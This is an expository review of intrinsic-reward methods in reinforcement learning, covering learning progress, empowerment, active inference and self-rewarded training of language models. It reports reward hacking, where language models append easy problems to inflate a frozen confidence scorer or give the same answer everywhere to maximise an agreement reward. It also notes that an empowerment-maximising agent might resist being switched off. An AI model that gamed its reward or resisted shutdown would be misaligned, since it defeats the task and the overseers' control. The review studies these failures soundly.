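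Houthooft and colleagues tested the bonus on simulated control problems with very rare rewards. In one, a car had to build enough momentum to escape a valley. In another, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah received no reward until it had moved forward more than five units. They ran each method from 10 random starts. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents rewarded for information gain reached it in most cases.

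That is good evidence that information gain helps an agent explore, but weaker evidence that information gain protects the agent from distraction, because none of these problems included anything like a television showing static.

Information gain is very close to compression progress. Houthooft and colleagues showed that if the agent's beliefs are exactly right given its evidence, compression progress (the bits it saves) equals the divergence that measures information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. They tried both versions and found no significant difference, probably because they are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly.

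It matters what an agent is rewarded for learning about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent rewarded for learning about the present state of the world. If it throws a fair die, it gains about 2.6 bits by seeing which face is up. It can keep throwing the die forever and gain another 2.6 bits each time. The agent avoids this trap only if it is rewarded for learning how the die behaves, because it can learn that the die is fair only once.

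### A robot on a play mat

The best-known robot rewarded for learning progress was a Sony robot dog. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could learn to manipulate. It could turn its head, bite and swat, and it could sense an object in front of it, something in its mouth or something swinging. It received no reward for doing anything in particular with the toys.

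A robot that rewards itself whenever a single running average of its prediction error falls can earn reward without learning. If it turned from a random screen, where its error was 0.25, to a blank wall, where its error was 0.02, the average would fall by far more than it does during real learning. The robot could earn this reward repeatedly by switching between the screen and the wall.

The robot therefore had to compare its prediction errors only across similar experiences. It recorded every situation it had been in, what it did and what happened next. At first, all these experiences belonged to one region. When a region contained too many of them, the robot split it in two, choosing the split that made the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. For example, biting with a toy in front of it might end up in a different region from biting at the air. Each region had its own predictor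 and error history. The robot mostly chose actions from the region where errors had recently been falling fastest, and occasionally chose one at random to learn about other regions.

Its interests developed in a fairly consistent order. It started by moving more or less at random. Then it spent periods mostly on one action, such as biting or swatting, without much regard for whether anything was there. Later it aimed these movements at the toys but often chose the wrong one, trying to bite a toy that it could only swat. Finally it learned which toy to bite and which to swat.

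*The Playground Experiment*, an earlier report on the project by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, emphasises that nobody programmed this sequence. The robot moved from easy activities to harder ones because an easy activity stops producing reward once the robot has learned it. The robot worked out the order itself, but the designers strongly influenced what there was to learn by supplying ready-made biting and swatting movements and picking toys to suit them.

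### Why progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is usually a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the error on a single attempt at the learnable activity in the first example typically differs from its average by 0.2. An average over 25 attempts is then uncertain by 0.04. Progress is the difference between two such averages, an earlier one and a later one, so its uncertainty is about 0.057, when the real progress was only 0.08. If the agent can also choose from a dozen random activities whose errors vary just as much, at least one of them may well appear to be improving faster than the learnable one.

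More attempts would make the estimate less noisy, but only slowly. Cutting the uncertainty to a quarter takes 16 times as many, or 400 attempts before and 400 after. By then the agent may have finished learning the activity, and the estimate would be out of date.

Testing an old copy of the model and the current one on the same observations removes some of the noise, because a hard example raises both errors. This comparison doesn't help with an activity the agent has never tried, because the agent has no errors to compare and has to guess from activities that seem similar.

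Progress can also be zero for a while in something worth learning. A child who can't yet count makes no progress in multiplication, so a measure of progress gives multiplication the same score as white noise. An agent in the child's position needs to return to multiplication after learning to count, but the reward gives it no incentive to do so. This is one reason these agents usually make some choices at random.

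Even a perfect measure of learning progress would reward an agent for learning useless things. An agent could make steady progress for years by memorising telephone directories. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its future tasks, and explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". This assumption is reasonable for an agent with plenty of time, but one with a deadline could waste most of its time learning things irrelevant to its task.

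### Agents that choose their own goals

The robot dog chose among actions according to how well it was learning to predict their results. A more recent approach is to let the agent choose among goals, such as stacking two blocks, and measure how well it is learning to reach them. Researchers call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, define autotelic agents as those that set their own goals and learn to achieve them using their own learning signals. (Whether choosing a goal in this way makes it the agent's own is a separate question.)

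An autotelic agent has two decisions to make. It first chooses a goal, and then it chooses actions that might achieve it. It can reward itself for success by checking whether, say, the blocks are stacked. Learning progress enters at the first step, where the error in the earlier formula gives way to a success rate:

progress on a goal = recent success rate − earlier success rate

Suppose the agent can pick up a block 95 per cent of the time, the same as last week. Its success rate at stacking two blocks has risen from 30 to 45 per cent, and it has never managed to stack ten. The agent is improving only at stacking two blocks, so it should spend most of its time on that. Sigaud and colleagues describe children playing similarly, avoiding goals that are much too easy or much too hard.

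A designer may prefer to use the size of the change and ignore its direction. If learning to stack interfered with picking up blocks, and the agent's success at picking them up dropped from 95 to 70 per cent, the drop would count as 25 points of change and the agent would go back to practise. If only improvement counted, the agent would have no reason to return to picking up blocks until its success rate began to rise again.

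Progress is much harder to estimate when there are many goals. If an agent has 10,000 goals and needs 50 attempts at each to measure its progress, it needs half a million attempts just to find out what to practise. People can express even more goals than that in language. An expert can sort the goals into categories so that the agent only has to estimate progress for each category, but then the agent depends on the expert's idea of which goals belong together.

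In *MAGELLAN* (2025), the agent contains a large language model, and its goals are sentences. A module uses the language model to learn which goals are related in meaning, and uses these relations to predict the agent's progress on each goal. For instance, if the agent has been getting better at growing carrots, the module may predict that it would also get better at growing potatoes, even if it has rarely tried. When the agent used these predictions to choose what to practise, it learned to achieve every goal in a large set.

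Goals with similar wording do not always allow similar progress. "Lift the cup" and "lift the car" differ by only two letters, but a robot that is making progress with the first will probably make none with the second. Because the module learns from the agent's own results, a few failures with the car should correct the prediction, which takes far fewer attempts than trying every goal 50 times. *MAGELLAN* also suggests using the method to choose exercises for human students, such as those in a large collection of mathematical word problems.

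### Do people and animals follow learning progress?

People also appear to keep track of their learning progress when choosing what to explore, though it isn't the only thing that guides them. Success in artificial agents doesn't show that human curiosity works this way, but *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2021) tested people directly. Participants moved freely among four learning tasks of varying difficulty, one of which was random and impossible to learn. The mathematical models that best predicted their choices included both learning progress and how often they answered correctly. Participants seemed to use their rate of correct answers to avoid tasks that were too easy.

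Evidence from a much simpler animal is less favourable. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 intrinsic rewards with the behaviour of nine fruit flies. Other researchers had recorded each fly's brain activity while it walked on a floating ball in the dark for half an hour with its head held still. In one part of the brain, activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn gave some indication of whether the fly would turn left or right.

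Kutscher and colleagues trained 20 simulated flies in arenas with obstacles and smells. Ten times a second, each fly chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. Each fly trained on a different intrinsic reward, with no other reward, for 50 million decisions. The experimenters then switched off learning and put each fly on a virtual ball in the dark for nine half-hour runs.

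The reward that fitted best came from a method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), not from learning progress. A DIAYN agent receives a number at the start of each episode, and a second network predicts that number from what the agent observes. The agent gets more reward the easier the number is to predict, so it learns a recognisably different way of behaving, called a skill, for each number.

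The table compares the flies with three of the agents. The last two columns show how accurately a simple statistical model could predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead, first from activity in the brain or network and then from the fly's movements alone. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
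| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Learning progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |

In the flies, brain activity predicted turns better than movement did, and of these three agents, only DIAYN showed the same pattern. The learning-progress agent turned left about 35 times for every right turn, so its movements predicted its turns fairly well, and its internal activity predicted them less well. Nine of the 20 agents did worse, never turning at all or turning in only one direction.

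DIAYN also came closest to matching the differences between flies. One fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left turns and 543 right turns. The DIAYN agent's skills varied about as widely. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly might have one fairly fixed way of exploring, with the variety spread across the population.

Part of this match comes from the design of the test. DIAYN received a different skill on each of its nine runs, whereas the learning-progress agent used the same policy every time and so had much less opportunity to vary. The design can't explain all of the match, because an untrained network that also received a different number on each run varied much less than DIAYN. But Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, and a second training run might have produced a learning-progress agent that favoured the right side or neither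 side. Some of the flies' own bias may have come from how the original researchers mounted them on the ball.

The study is a particularly poor test of learning-progress theories, which predict how an animal's interests change as it learns. These agents had stopped learning before the test began, and there was little to discover on a ball in the dark. A much better test would let flies choose between a pattern they could learn and one they couldn't, as people could in the 2021 study.

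## What is empowerment, and how does an agent maximise it?

An agent rewarded for learning stops earning reward when there is nothing left to learn, but it may still be better off in some places than in others. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. They would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned for much the same reason.

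In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure this, which they called empowerment. They treated the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The action goes in at one end, the world may distort its effects, and the observation comes out at the other end. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, and empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

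empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present state, A is its action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between A and S′. The formula uses the action probabilities, p(a), that maximise this mutual information.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any agent in any surroundings. Their examples included money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. They suggested that animals without a more specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, because natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a separate response to every situation. Salge and colleagues favour this idea but acknowledge that the evidence for it is not conclusive.

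### Counting options on a grid

In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It observes only its own position. The table gives its empowerment for a single move.

| Position | Different results | Empowerment |
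|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 4 | 2 bits |
| Cell with one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Walls on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

A single wall doesn't change the number of different results the robot can produce. It loses one cell it could have moved to, but it can now stay where it is by bumping into the wall, which it can't do in an open cell. In a corner, two of the moves leave it in place, so it can produce only three different results.

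With two moves, the robot has 16 possible sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Going north and then east, for example, leads to the same cell as going east and then north. If there are no walls nearby, the 16 sequences lead to nine different cells, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

The maximum in the formula matters when several actions do the same thing. If the robot in the corner chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give a more extreme case, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions have one result and the last has another. Choosing all 100 equally often gives about 0.08 bits. But the agent effectively has two options, so the maximum is 1 bit, which it reaches by choosing each result half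 the time.

Randomness adds nothing to an agent's empowerment. Suppose the robot's open cell also has a lamp that turns on or off at random. The robot's observations now have an entropy of 3 bits instead of 2, but knowing its move still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so its empowerment is still 2 bits. A television showing static would not increase its empowerment either. A button that switched the television to a random channel would give the robot exactly one more option, because a new picture would show that it had pressed the button. Its empowerment would rise to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, however many channels there were.

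Randomness can also reduce empowerment by making the results of different actions harder to tell apart, as it did for the robot on slippery ice.

### Having options without using them

Empowerment measures the options an agent has, whether or not it uses them. A robot that can drive in four directions across an open field has an empowerment of 2 bits at every step, even if it always drives north and its path is completely predictable.

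To raise its empowerment, an agent has to move to a state with higher empowerment or change its surroundings. Choosing more varied actions doesn't raise the empowerment of its present state, because the formula already assumes the best possible choice. The simplest method is for the agent to use its world model to predict where each action would lead, calculate the empowerment there and take the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment. A robot in a dead end (1 bit) would move along the corridor (1.58 bits) and out into an open room (2 bits).

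A curious agent explores the next room to find out what is there, while an agent that maximises empowerment will stay in a well-connected room even if it knows little about the rest of the building. Salge and colleagues see curiosity and empowerment as complementary.

Klyubin and colleagues first tested the measure in a maze of 100 cells, where the agent could move in four directions or stand still. They calculated its empowerment over five steps, which ranged from 3.46 bits in cells where it could reach 11 cells to 5.52 bits where it could reach 46. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze. Such a cell is a useful position for an agent that doesn't yet know where it will have to go, and the agent can find one by looking only five steps ahead. This works only if the rest of the maze is fairly similar to the part within those five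 steps.

### Calculating empowerment

When actions have uncertain results, counting is not enough. The standard method for small worlds is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the results differ from the average results of all the actions. If the divergence is d bits, it multiplies the action's probability by 2 to the power d. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats.

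In the corner, each move starts with a probability of 1/4. The two blocked moves share a result that occurs half the time, so their divergence is 1 bit, and the algorithm doubles their probabilities. The other two moves each have a result that occurs a quarter of the time, so their divergence is 2 bits, and the algorithm quadruples their probabilities. After rescaling, the blocked moves have a probability of 1/6 each and the others 1/3 each. All three results are now equally likely, which gives the correct answer of 1.58 bits. In a noisy world, the algorithm needs more rounds and stops when the estimate barely changes.

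Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. For continuous quantities such as speed, Jung and colleagues estimated empowerment by drawing 200 random outcomes for each sequence and comparing them with the outcomes of every other sequence. With 125 sequences, each round of the calculation takes about 3 million comparisons for a single state. Salge and colleagues considered this too slow for controlling a robot.

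Belikov explains a shortcut that avoids listing the sequences. It uses an inverse model, like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, to guess the agent's actions from their results. The reward is

reward = log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s, and q(a|s,s′) is the probability the inverse model assigns to that action once the next state s′ is also known. The agent's reward is highest for actions that are hard to predict in advance but easy to identify from their results.

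In an open cell, a robot that chooses all four moves equally often earns log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits, every time. In a dead end, the same policy earns 2 bits when the robot gets out, which happens a quarter of the time. When the robot hits a wall, it could have tried any of the three blocked moves, so the inverse model assigns each a probability of 1/3 and the reward is about 0.42 bits. The average is 0.81 bits. If the robot instead chose the open direction half the time, it would earn 1 bit for every move, which is its true empowerment in the dead end.

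On average, this reward can't exceed the mutual information between the agent's actions and their results. It falls short by the divergence between the inverse model's predictions and the true probabilities. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all policies, so the average reward is a lower bound on empowerment, known as a variational bound. Training the inverse model to predict more accurately and the policy to get more reward can bring the bound closer to the true value.

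However, this shortcut rewards an agent for using its options, not just for having them. The robot that always drives north has an empowerment of 2 bits, but its reward under this formula is zero because its action is completely predictable. An agent trained on the bound therefore has to keep varying its actions, whereas an agent that calculates empowerment directly can stand in the middle of a room and do nothing. Researchers may describe both as maximising empowerment, so it helps to check which one they built.

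Rewarding one action at a time can also miss what several actions achieve together. Suppose a lamp lights up only if two switches are in different positions, and the agent sets them one after the other at random. Setting the first switch has no visible effect. If the agent doesn't remember the first setting, the lamp's state gives no information about the second, so the reward for each action is zero. Yet the agent could control the lamp completely by planning both settings, so its empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. One remedy is to reward whole plans. DIAYN does something similar when it rewards an agent for making its skill easy to identify.

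### Pendulums, bicycles and blocks

The best-known experiments use balancing tasks. Jung and colleagues simulated a pole that initially hung straight down from a motor too weak to lift it in one go. At each step, the agent chose among five motor settings by comparing only the three-step empowerment of the states they would lead to. It swung the pole back and forth to gather speed, brought it upright and kept it there.

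Nobody had given the agent the upright position as a goal. Jung and colleagues also calculated the best way to reach that position, and the agent's behaviour nearly matched it. This behaviour makes sense because a small push to either side near the top can greatly change the pole's course, while gravity pulls a hanging pole back towards the bottom.

In another version, the agent had to learn how the pole moved. Where its predictions were uncertain, it assumed that its empowerment might be high, so it had a reason to try unfamiliar actions. It settled into its final behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. An algorithm called RMAX, which did have the upright position as its goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, though it ended up somewhat better at the task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because RMAX had to divide the possible states into a grid and try every action in each cell,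 while the other agent used a model that could generalise from a few examples.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it failed, no rider could have prevented the fall. Once the bicycle had tipped more than 12 degrees, no action had any effect, so its empowerment was zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with an agent's death. An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid that state, so it might resist being switched off.

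The most difficult task was the acrobot, a simulated gymnast hanging from a bar who can exert force only at the hips. The agent swung the gymnast up into a handstand and held it there. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Jung and colleagues gave the agent a balancing action in addition to its two ordinary ones. The balancing action differed from both of the others only near the handstand, so the agent had three distinct actions there and two elsewhere. Adding it may therefore have raised empowerment in the position the experimenters wanted the agent to reach.

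An agent can also gain options by altering its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. To save time, they estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences. Agents with different abilities produced noticeably different structures, suited to what each could do. When the world contained a hazard, an agent first made sure it survived and then made more of the world accessible to itself. The random sampling also led agents to solve the same problem in different ways.

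### Why the settings matter

These results depend heavily on what the designer lets the agent sense and do. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by putting a box in the middle of a grid. If the agent could see the box and push it, its empowerment was highest near the box, because it could change the box's position as well as its own. If it could push the box but not see it, every cell had the same empowerment, as though the box weren't there. If the box was too heavy to push, empowerment was lower nearby because the box blocked the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

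Empowerment depends just as much on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Looking one step ahead, an agent in the middle of a tiny room has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With 100 steps, it could reach every cell of the 100-cell maze from anywhere, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere and it would have no reason to go anywhere in particular. Giving an agent perfect memory of its past actions has a similar effect, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different observation. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that knows and can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another.

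A stronger motor can reverse the agent's preferences. In some simulations with a more powerful motor, the pendulum stayed at the bottom, because the motor could move it from there to anywhere it might need to go. Empowerment therefore makes the upright position a goal when the motor is weak, but not in general.

For continuous movements, the designer also has to choose how much noise to assume. A robot that could set and read its arm's angle with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, because a number with endless decimal places can carry any amount of information. If the assumed noise is too low, every action appears to have a different result and all states look equally good, while if it is too high, all actions appear to have the same result. Jung and colleagues found suitable values for the noise, the horizon and the length of a step by trial and error for each task.

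The formula doesn't mention a handstand or an upright pole, but the researchers adjusted its settings until the agents did something sensible, which weakens the claim that the agents found the goals by themselves. Jung and colleagues point out that all of their tasks involve staying "alive" and that empowerment would not help an agent hold the pole at some arbitrary angle. An agent that maximises empowerment would probably also do badly if it had to reach a particular corner of a maze, because corners offer few options.

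### Getting stuck

An agent that only moves to neighbouring states with higher empowerment can get stuck in one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the maze, the agent can stand still, so it will stay there for good. The pendulum avoids this because it can't stop in mid-swing, and its momentum carries it through states with lower empowerment to better ones.

Belikov describes another trap, in which an agent becomes absorbed in a switch with many settings. If the agent can turn a dial to any of 1,024 positions and see the result, the dial gives it an empowerment of 10 bits, five times as much as an open cell on the grid. The agent could keep turning the dial indefinitely. A robot could likewise earn reward by filling a notebook with random symbols, because anyone reading them later could tell exactly what it had done. Two agents could do the same by exchanging meaningless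 messages, as long as each message got a distinct and predictable reply.

An agent rewarded for empowerment stays with something it controls completely, which is in a way the reverse of the noisy-TV problem, where an agent rewarded for surprise stays with something it can't predict. Belikov argues from the formulas and does not report an experiment, but the argument is convincing, at least for agents with no other reward and nothing to interrupt them. Belikov doubts that a better reward would solve the problem and suggests limiting the agent's energy, so that it would have to leave the dial to recharge before its actions stopped working reliably.

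An agent can also underestimate its empowerment in states it knows little about. If its world model predicts the results of its actions poorly, it can't tell those results apart, and the state seems to offer little control. An unfamiliar room may then look as bad as a patch of ice, so the agent would avoid it and never find out how much it could do there. The agent explores if it treats uncertain states as promising, as the pendulum agent did, but that rule has to be added because it doesn't follow from maximising empowerment.

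### Maximum occupancy and active inference

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment is closely related to two other theories that try to explain purposeful behaviour without a specific task. In all three, the agent tries to keep its possibilities as varied as it can, subject to some constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that the variety has to come from the agent's own actions.

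The first of these theories, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards an agent for taking varied paths through its possible actions and states:

reward = −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s,a)

The first term favours actions the agent seldom chooses, the second favours improbable results, and α and β set their weights. An agent with a positive β would seek out the ice, because it can't predict where it will slide. Kiefer notes that a negative β makes the agent prefer predictable results, which is close to empowerment.

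Maximum occupancy is not quite the same as empowerment, because it rewards an agent for varying its actions even when they make no difference. Suppose the robot has walls on all sides but can still try all four moves. With α at 1 and base-2 logarithms, choosing among them with equal probability gives it 2 bits per step from the first term. The second term is zero whatever β is, because the result of each move is certain. But the robot's empowerment is zero, because every move leaves it in the same place.

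Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives the agent a model that includes the observations it expects or prefers to have. The agent favours courses of action with a low expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. A robot that prefers to see a full battery would therefore leave an open room for a cramped charging station. An agent maximising empowerment would do so only if an empty battery would reduce its options within its horizon.

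Friston and colleagues claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all courses of action are equally risky. Kiefer supports this claim by rewriting empowerment as a free energy. The derivation shows how closely the two theories are related, but it sets aside preferences, which often decide the agent's behaviour.

Supporters of maximum occupancy have reported that their agents behave in more varied ways than agents using either of the other two methods. Kiefer objects that the agents in these experiments could observe the whole state of the world, so ambiguity was always zero and an important part of active inference had no effect. The original maximum occupancy experiments also set β to zero by default, so they mostly tested the variety of actions.

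Kiefer's main disagreement with maximum occupancy is about death. Its supporters say that an agent seeking variety will try to stay alive, because a dead agent has no variety. Kiefer replies that this is true only because the simulations treat death as a single, unchanging state. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and entropy increases, so an agent that only maximised entropy ought to find death attractive.

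This is a good objection to rewarding all variety in the world, but a weaker one to rewarding variety in the agent's own actions, since a dead agent doesn't act. Kiefer answers that counting only the agent's actions already assumes a distinction between the agent and the rest of the world, and that maintaining this distinction is the hidden constraint. In the simulations, the programmer defines the distinction before the agent starts acting.

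## Can language models train on reward they produce themselves?

The agents described so far act in mazes, video games and simulated bodies. Since 2025, researchers have also tried using self-generated reward to train language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself.

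The reasons for training language models on reward they produce themselves are mostly practical. A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to reward it for correct answers, but someone has to supply the answers or write tests to check the model's code. This is expensive, and it won't work for problems that nobody can solve yet.

Most of the new methods keep the usual training procedure and change only the reward. Typically, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a formula compares each answer's reward with the rest:

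advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all eight got the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

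### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with their own confidence as the only reward. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If it has no idea what comes next, these probabilities are all equal. The method, called Intuitor, measures how far they are from equal:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(equal probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

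KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.6 bits, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 3 bits. Self-certainty doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so using it as a reward relies on models usually being less confident about questions they can't answer.

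Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 3 billion weights, on 7,500 competition maths problems. The table compares a reward for confidence with two other rewards, one for matching the known answer and one for matching the model's own most common answer. Scores are percentages.

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
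|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for its own confidence worked slightly worse on maths than rewarding it for matching known answers, but better on code, which the model had not practised. Zhao and colleagues think it did better on code because the reward covers every step of the reasoning, not only the result. The trained model often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

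Some of the gain probably came from tidier answers. A smaller Qwen model initially wrote repetitive gibberish in response to chat-style prompts and scored 0.2 per cent on the school maths test. After training on its own confidence, it scored 71.1 per cent. The model could probably already do much of the arithmetic and learned to answer in an orderly form, since this training is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

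The reward is also easy to exploit if the scorer stays fixed. When a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of each answer. This raised its average confidence, but its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the scorer was the current model, which changed throughout training.

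That is encouraging, but the experiments used fairly small models and few problems. Similar rewards are less stable. *No Free Lunch* (2025) lists two that favour low entropy, one at each token and the other over the whole answer. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training to minimise entropy ended in collapse.

### Rewarding agreement

Another option is to let the model vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct:

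reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

Training on the test questions without their answers raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH500. Training on one set of questions also raised its scores on others, so it had not simply settled on answers to the test.

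After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote among 64 answers, even though its reward came from majority voting. A model that gets better at one question may also get better at related ones, which improves later votes.

Rewarding answers that match the most common one can work even when that answer is often wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. On AIME, the most common answer was initially right for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's mistakes were so varied that, when the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

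But a high percentage of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 3 are right, and the other 51 are wrong in different ways. Those 51 correctly get zero, so about 80 per cent of the rewards are correct. Yet every answer that gets a 1 is wrong, and training will make that wrong answer more common. The model can improve on this question only if what it learns from other questions changes the vote.

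The gains therefore depend on what the model could already do. A smaller maths model improved by 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels, but by only 17 on the hardest. Before training, it got 26 per cent of the easiest questions right, and its answers to them averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, they averaged 624. The model was probably able to solve many of these questions already but rambled without reaching an answer.

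On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 29.1 per cent, not far above guessing, and fell to 27.7 after training. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 48.1 to 53.0. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which training on agreement beat practising related tasks from a large collection only for the strongest model tested.

### Collapse to a single answer

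If the most common answer is wrong, this reward reinforces the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct.

A model trained on many questions can also find a single answer that earns the reward on all of them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using agreement among its own answers as the reward, then tested it on separate competition questions. Its best score was about twice its score before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model rewarded for giving the known correct answers.

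The third set had about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when they trained for longer.

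*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that, after 846 updates, answered "0" both when asked how to prepare a sugar solution and when asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model had worked out the correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, in its reasoning, but it earned full reward because all its attempts ended in 0.

A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself can make itself perfectly predictable and stop solving problems, which is close to the opposite of the noisy-TV problem. This collapse is not unusual. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the accuracy of majority voting dropped sharply during training in all three Qwen models it tested.

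Models trained on small sets of questions seem less likely to end up giving the same answer to every question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME questions alone, it soon answered each question the same way on almost every attempt, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that its answers to each question converged before it could learn a single answer to use for all of them. After that, every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

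They also tested three ways to avoid collapse on the larger set:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small sample of questions with known answers.
- They trained on the easiest third of the questions, which they could identify by how strongly the model agreed with itself.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed.

The third remedy uses a fixed list of answers, whereas Intuitor failed when its confidence scorer was frozen. A frozen scorer will score any text, so the model can search for text that gets a high score. The list has a separate answer for each question, so answering "0" every time earns very little. But the list still contains the original model's mistakes.

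Most work in 2026 has tried to improve majority voting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of answers to a single winner discards useful information, especially on hard questions, where the right answer may be in the minority. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear once they lose their majority. Its method tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer has changed, and intervenes on questions that seem at risk. Both measurements come from the model's own answers, so neither can show directly which answer is right.

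*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check answers, which can reject a wrong answer even when it is popular. This fix is more direct, but the reward no longer comes only from the model. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) left the reward unchanged and selected which questions to train on.

### Problems the model sets itself

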